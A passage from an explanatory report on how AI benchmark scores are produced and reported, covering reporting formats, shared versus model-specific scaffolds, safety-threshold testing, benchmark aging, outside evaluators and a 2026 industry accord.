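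To find out which setting caused the difference, the tester can start from P and change one setting at a time until the protocol matches Q. The order of the changes can matter, because a larger token budget may have no effect while the scaffold stops the agent after 50 steps but a large effect once that limit is removed. Repeating the changes from Q back to P is therefore worthwhile.

Sometimes only one of the models is available, because a developer has withdrawn the other or never released it. The tester can still run the available model under the protocol used for the other, if that model's developer has published enough detail. In the invented example, running A under Q would give 72%, reducing its lead over B's published 68% from ten points to four. Without B's answers to individual questions, the tester cannot use the paired test and must use the wider, unpaired interval.

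## Reporting rules and shared protocols

Anyone who wants to rerun a published comparison needs to know how each developer produced its score, and developers often leave that out. One remedy is disclosure, in which whoever publishes a score also publishes the protocol behind it. The other is a shared protocol that all testers agree to follow beforehand. Disclosure lets readers see that two scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't make them comparable. A shared protocol makes scores comparable only under the conditions it sets, and the choice of conditions can favour one of the models.

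### What the reporting formats cover

Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever to hold test results from any source. Each record has sections for who ran the test, which model they ran and how they accessed it, the generation settings, the results and, optionally, the individual replies. The entry for the metric includes its range and whether a lower number is better, since 0.31 would be a good score on a test of toxic language but a poor pass@1 on programming problems. Records can be incomplete, so the collection can include old results that a stricter format would exclude. Conflicting results, such as LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, have separate records.

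Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues built on these records, flags missing settings and differences between set-ups. The researchers drew on 730 recommendations from 52 papers but kept only items likely to leave a published trace. They left preregistration, in which testers record their plan before they have results, to cover commitments made before a test.

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a ten-field reporting card for systems that combine a model with other components, such as a search index or a set of tools. Pattnayak and Bhatia tried to reconstruct the test set-ups of 20 papers from the papers and their appendices alone, and succeeded for two. Missing information about randomness, such as the number of runs, was an obstacle in 80% of cases, and missing prompts in 60%. The test was strict because it deliberately excluded released code, where researchers often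 put such details.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting safety tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on a benchmark's original paper to explain the scoring. For full credit, the developer also has to state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before the test. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a weak test with a complete description could get full marks.

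The table compares these formats with the advice that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives outside testers. Evaluation Cards takes its information about test runs from Every Eval Ever, so the two share a column.

| | Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards | ReproEvalCard | STREAM | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Name, range and direction | Metric and aggregation method | Scoring method; mean, maximum or similar | Metric and aggregation method |
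| Attempts | Number of samples | Number of runs, random seeds | Number of runs, with uncertainty | Number per question |
| Prompt | Template | Prompts for the model and the grader | Part of the elicitation description | Template and every change made while tuning |
| Scaffold | Tools and test environment | Tools, interfaces and logs of intermediate steps | Part of the elicitation description | Left to other guidance |
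| Budget | Reply length; limits on agent runs | No separate field | No separate criterion | Reasoning effort |
| Grader | How the tester computed the metric | Grading model, version and decision rule | Grader, process and any comparison with other graders | Same for every model; checked against people |

Of the rows in the table, budget is covered least well. Differences in budget probably explain some of the largest gaps in agent tests, but only Every Eval Ever has a clear place to record an agent's budget limits, and the June audit found no agent record that included them.

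The network's advice builds on a US draft called AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first public version came out on January 30, 2026, and comments closed on March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, and following it is voluntary. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The network was still linking to the first draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, the extra help that people get from a model compared with, say, an internet search. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

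The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a broader requirement. The network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model tests to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result must be sound under the test's own conditions, carry over to real use, and come out the same when someone repeats the test. A company can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording its settings, but two companies can use different settings and both demonstrate it. Even if xAI reproduced Grok 3's 64-vote score, it wouldn't be comparable with o3-mini's score from a single attempt.

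### One score, bare and in full

Reuel and colleagues give "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as an example of a score reported without context. Their software traces the score through five levels: the MATH family of tests, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, a part called advanced-math, and accuracy as the metric. This tells a reader which questions and metric were used, but the reader still needs to know the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the limit on reply length.

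An agent test needs a longer record. Suppose a launch post gives model A's score on a programming benchmark as "62%". The full record might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester | The model's developer, September 2026 |
| Model | Model A, release of September 1, through the developer's own interface |
| Questions | Benchmark version 1.2; 200 of 206 tasks, because six would not start on the tester's machines |
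| Metric | pass@1: 620 successes in 1,000 attempts, five per task |
| Other counts | At least one success on 148 tasks (74%); five successes on 96 tasks (48%) |
| Standard error | 3.0 points |
| Prompt | Full text attached, including the system message |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, default temperature |
| Scaffold | Public scaffold, version 2.0, with a command line and a file editor; no web access |
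| Budget per attempt | 500,000 tokens, 100 steps, two hours, 8 GB of memory |
| Attempts that hit a limit | 38, all counted as failures |
| Server errors | 12, all rerun |
| Grader | The benchmark's hidden tests; a solution must pass every one |
| Safeguards | On; no other model took over |
| Tuning | Prompt chosen on 40 separate tasks |
| Logs | All 1,000 attempts, published |

Suppose a rival's developer reports a score of 70%, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The record includes A's score under the same rule, 74%, so readers can see that A is four points ahead on that measure without rerunning any tests. Comparing the rival's 70% with A's 62%, which was scored under a different rule, would put A eight points behind.

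Readers can also put limits on other effects. If A had failed every attempt at the six missing tasks, its score would be 620/1,030, or 60.2%, and if it had succeeded every time, 650/1,030, or 63.1%. If the agent otherwise worked the same way, a larger budget could have changed only the 38 attempts that hit a limit, so it could have raised the score to at most 65.8%. However, readers can't tell from the record what A would have scored in the rival's scaffold, so someone has to run that test.

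### Why the forms stay empty

Filling in a record like this takes work, and evaluators have rarely done it by choice. Reuel and colleagues observe that documentation completed by hand is not widely used. Consistent with this, IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that, in the collected results, model providers identified the serving platform only 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time.

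Batzner and colleagues supply converters that turn logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into finished records, so testers who use those libraries have little to enter by hand. By May 2026 their collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These totals reflect how much the project and its contributors have gathered, including from leaderboards and papers, more than how many developers have adopted the format. Converters can't recover settings that nobody logged, and a company that uses private software has to write its own converter.

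People fill in reporting forms when somebody can insist on it. McCaslin and colleagues point to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials and to the reproducibility checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019 and other conferences adapted. A conference can reject a paper if its checklist is incomplete, but nobody has that power over a company's post announcing a new model. The nearest equivalents would be a regulator, a large customer that requires a full record before buying, or a leaderboard that refuses incomplete entries.

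There is little evidence so far that STREAM has been adopted. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, but all three reports came out before STREAM existed. ReproEvalCard appeared in July 2026, too recently to judge its adoption.

### A common scaffold or each model's best

People mainly disagree about how far shared protocols should go. If every model gets the same scaffold, prompt and budget, a difference in scores can't come from one developer's better software, and no developer can pick the set-up that suits its model best. CAISI and the public leaderboard for DeepSWE take roughly this approach. But a common set-up can understate what some models can do, as ARC Prize's plain scaffold did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

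Evaluators can instead give each model the setup that works best for it. Customers and attackers adapt their software to the model they use, so the tuned score may be closer to how the model performs in practice. But a developer may spend months on a scaffold for its own model and a few hours on one for a rival's, and readers can't tell how much of the gap came from the extra effort.

Tuning can also produce a gap by chance. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on one model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about three points. A rival model's score from a single prompt has no such upward bias.

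The network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring on a handful of questions, then, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the benchmark and scoring on the remaining 20–30%. On a short test, this split makes the score less precise. GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59 questions left for scoring, and with 50 questions the standard error at 77% correct is six points, twice as large as on the full set. On small benchmarks, it makes more sense to tune on separate practice tasks, as METR does, and keep every question for the score.

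Testers can avoid choosing between the two approaches by reporting both. Each model would have one score in the common set-up and one in its own best set-up, with the same grader, questions and spending limit for all. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, both scores show that GPT-6 Astra's large lead over Sol doesn't depend on the choice of scaffold. If the models had ranked differently in the two set-ups, the results wouldn't have supported a general lead for either. Reporting both scores also shows how much each model gains from better software, which matters to customers deciding whether to build it.

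A spending limit is necessary because a scaffold can use far more computation without doing better. IBM Research reports that when Every Eval Ever compared scaffolds, the choice significantly affected cost but did not necessarily improve performance. Allowing a "best" set-up with no limit would reward whichever developer was willing to spend the most.

### One rule for rankings, another for thresholds

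Testers have to treat models equally to rank them, but another model's score under the same conditions adds little when they are deciding whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold. A low score may only mean that the set-up did not bring the ability out, so a tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to search for the strongest set-up, even if nobody has tried it on other models.

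In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, while 60% or more would call for further testing. A model might score 52% in a scaffold shared by all the models tested and 66% in one built for it. The 52% score belongs in a table comparing models, but if the developer used it for the safety decision, the developer would be dismissing an ability that its own engineers had seen.

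| | Comparing models | Deciding on a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A common one, plus each model's best | The strongest that testers can find |
| Budget | Equal for all models | What a plausible attacker could spend |
| Attempts | Usually pass@1 | Fixed in advance to fit the threat |
| Refusals | The same treatment for every model | A version without refusals, if possible |
| Unclear result | A tie | The ability is not ruled out |

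A developer also benefits from a protocol that raises the score in a launch table, but in a safety report it may benefit from one that keeps the score below the threshold. It could describe both protocols honestly and still choose each to its own advantage. Registering the threshold protocol before the first run removes most of that freedom. However, STREAM only checks whether a report discloses if the protocol was registered, so a company that registered nothing can still earn credit by saying so.

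### How fixed tests age

A shared protocol also has to remain useful after developers become familiar with it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how quickly two programming benchmarks became less useful. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later. It recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after five months. Scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Developers can also train a model to work well in a particular public scaffold, so that the scaffold is no longer neutral.

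Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail: how people reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests contain, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. A second score would have been useful for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI did not publish which of the public tasks it had judged broken, so outsiders can't exclude those tasks and recalculate old scores.

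Keeping test questions secret slows both leaks and deliberate preparation. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The protocol of such a test can still be fully public.

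Only the developer can see the questions in a company's internal benchmark. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the test contains and gave no scores for other companies' models. The result may well show progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but readers can't use it to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's.

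When old questions are replaced, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless somebody connects the versions. The network recommends version numbers whose first digit changes when a test is significantly redesigned. Testers can then run a few older models on both versions to see how much the scores shift when the model stays the same. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has tightened its tests repeatedly since 1997 and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

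### Who should run the tests

Developers have the best access to their own models. They can test a model before release, switch off its refusals and give it the tools it was trained with. But they also have the most to gain from a favourable result, and they choose which results to publish.

Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a model, but they depend on the developer for access and often have little money. IBM Research puts the cost of reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever at up to $370,000, or less than two dollars for each of about 230,000 results. That estimate leaves out agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost much more. In the invented record above, 1,000 attempts at up to 500,000 tokens each would use up to 500 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model in one set-up could cost $2,500, and testing seven models in two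 set-ups could cost $35,000. That is a small sum for a frontier company, but it could be a serious expense for a small non-profit that has to repeat the tests for every new release. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

An outside tester can check a developer's work at much lower cost by reading its logs. If 5% of the logged attempts were scored incorrectly, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The tester could rescore the sample and confirm the number of attempts, the budget and the model version. The tester would still need to know that the developer had shared every run, not just the best ones, which is another reason to register the plan before testing.

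Outside testing can also be biased. The network advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's and investigate large discrepancies, because a faulty host can degrade a model without any visible error. This is sensible, but testers who look for faults only when their own score is lower will fix errors that lowered it but miss those that raised it, so their results will move closer to the developer's. Checking surprisingly high scores the same way would correct for this.

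Governments are best placed to handle tests with dangerous content, which neither a company nor a university can publish. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that should help US agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. Scale AI made it with the government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But voluntary testing depends on the company's cooperation, and a government that compares its own country's models with a competitor's has an interest in the result. CAISI partly guards against bias by choosing benchmarks before it sees the results.

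Developers can justify keeping less of the test protocol secret than they might like. McCaslin and colleagues let a company withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. Questions about how to make a pathogen more dangerous clearly qualify as sensitive. The number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the token limit would rarely help anyone build a weapon, and readers need them to compare two scores.

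One workable way to divide the work is for developers to run the full set of tests and publish their records, outside evaluators to check the logs and rerun the most important comparisons, and governments to run the tests whose content must stay secret. The outside evaluators would need funding that no single developer controls.

### What the companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The steps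 are voluntary, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and its text leaves open turning them into law.

None of these steps specifies how a company should produce a benchmark score. An auditor could confirm that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was genuine and that OpenAI's controls worked as described, and the launch table would still have listed that score next to a Sol score from a different scaffold. The auditors also depend on the companies they judge, because those companies hire them.

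*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the accord are to engage their auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the standards required a full record for every score behind a safety decision, the auditors would have something definite to check. The standards could also require one agreed protocol for the few dangerous-ability tests that several companies already run, such as ExploitGym. The companies' proposals for limits based on pretraining loss would need a similar agreement on the text and unit used to measure that loss.

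### Which false gaps each remedy would have stopped

The disputed comparisons from earlier sections offer a rough test of both remedies.

| Comparison | Did the publisher disclose the mismatch? | Would a shared protocol have prevented the false gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU | Yes, with matched results in an appendix | Yes, but the leader depends on the protocol |
| Grok 3 and o3-mini on AIME 2025 | Yes, with the label cons@64 | Yes |
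| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, in a footnote | Yes; a gap of 55 to 70 points would remain |
| o3 and earlier models on FrontierMath | Partly; OpenAI mentioned heavy computation | Mostly; o3 would still have led |
| Models before and after reinforcement learning on MATH-500 | Partly | Only if the prompt also suited the original model |
| LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B on the Open LLM Leaderboard | There was none; one program scored both | No; the shared protocol caused it |

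In the first three cases, the developer had disclosed the difference, but many readers were still misled. The disclosure later helped critics find the mismatch quickly and estimate how much of the gap it explained. A complete record would have helped more in the FrontierMath case, where outsiders could only guess how much of the drop came from computation, and in the case of the reinforcement-learning papers, where other researchers took months to expose the weak baselines.

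The last row shows why shared protocols alone are not enough. The leaderboard tested every model the same way and still wrongly ranked Falcon above LLaMA. Readers caught the error because Meta had published a conflicting score, and Hugging Face could trace it because the code of all three programs was public. If the leaderboard had been the only source of scores, or had kept its code private, the false ranking might have lasted much longer.

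Reporting each score with its test conditions would remedy the disclosed mismatches. In its table, OpenAI could have listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as "99.9% (own scaffold)" beside Sol's "7.8% (standard scaffold)", or left Sol's cell empty until someone had run the matching test. Evaluation Cards can flag such differences automatically when both records contain the scaffold.
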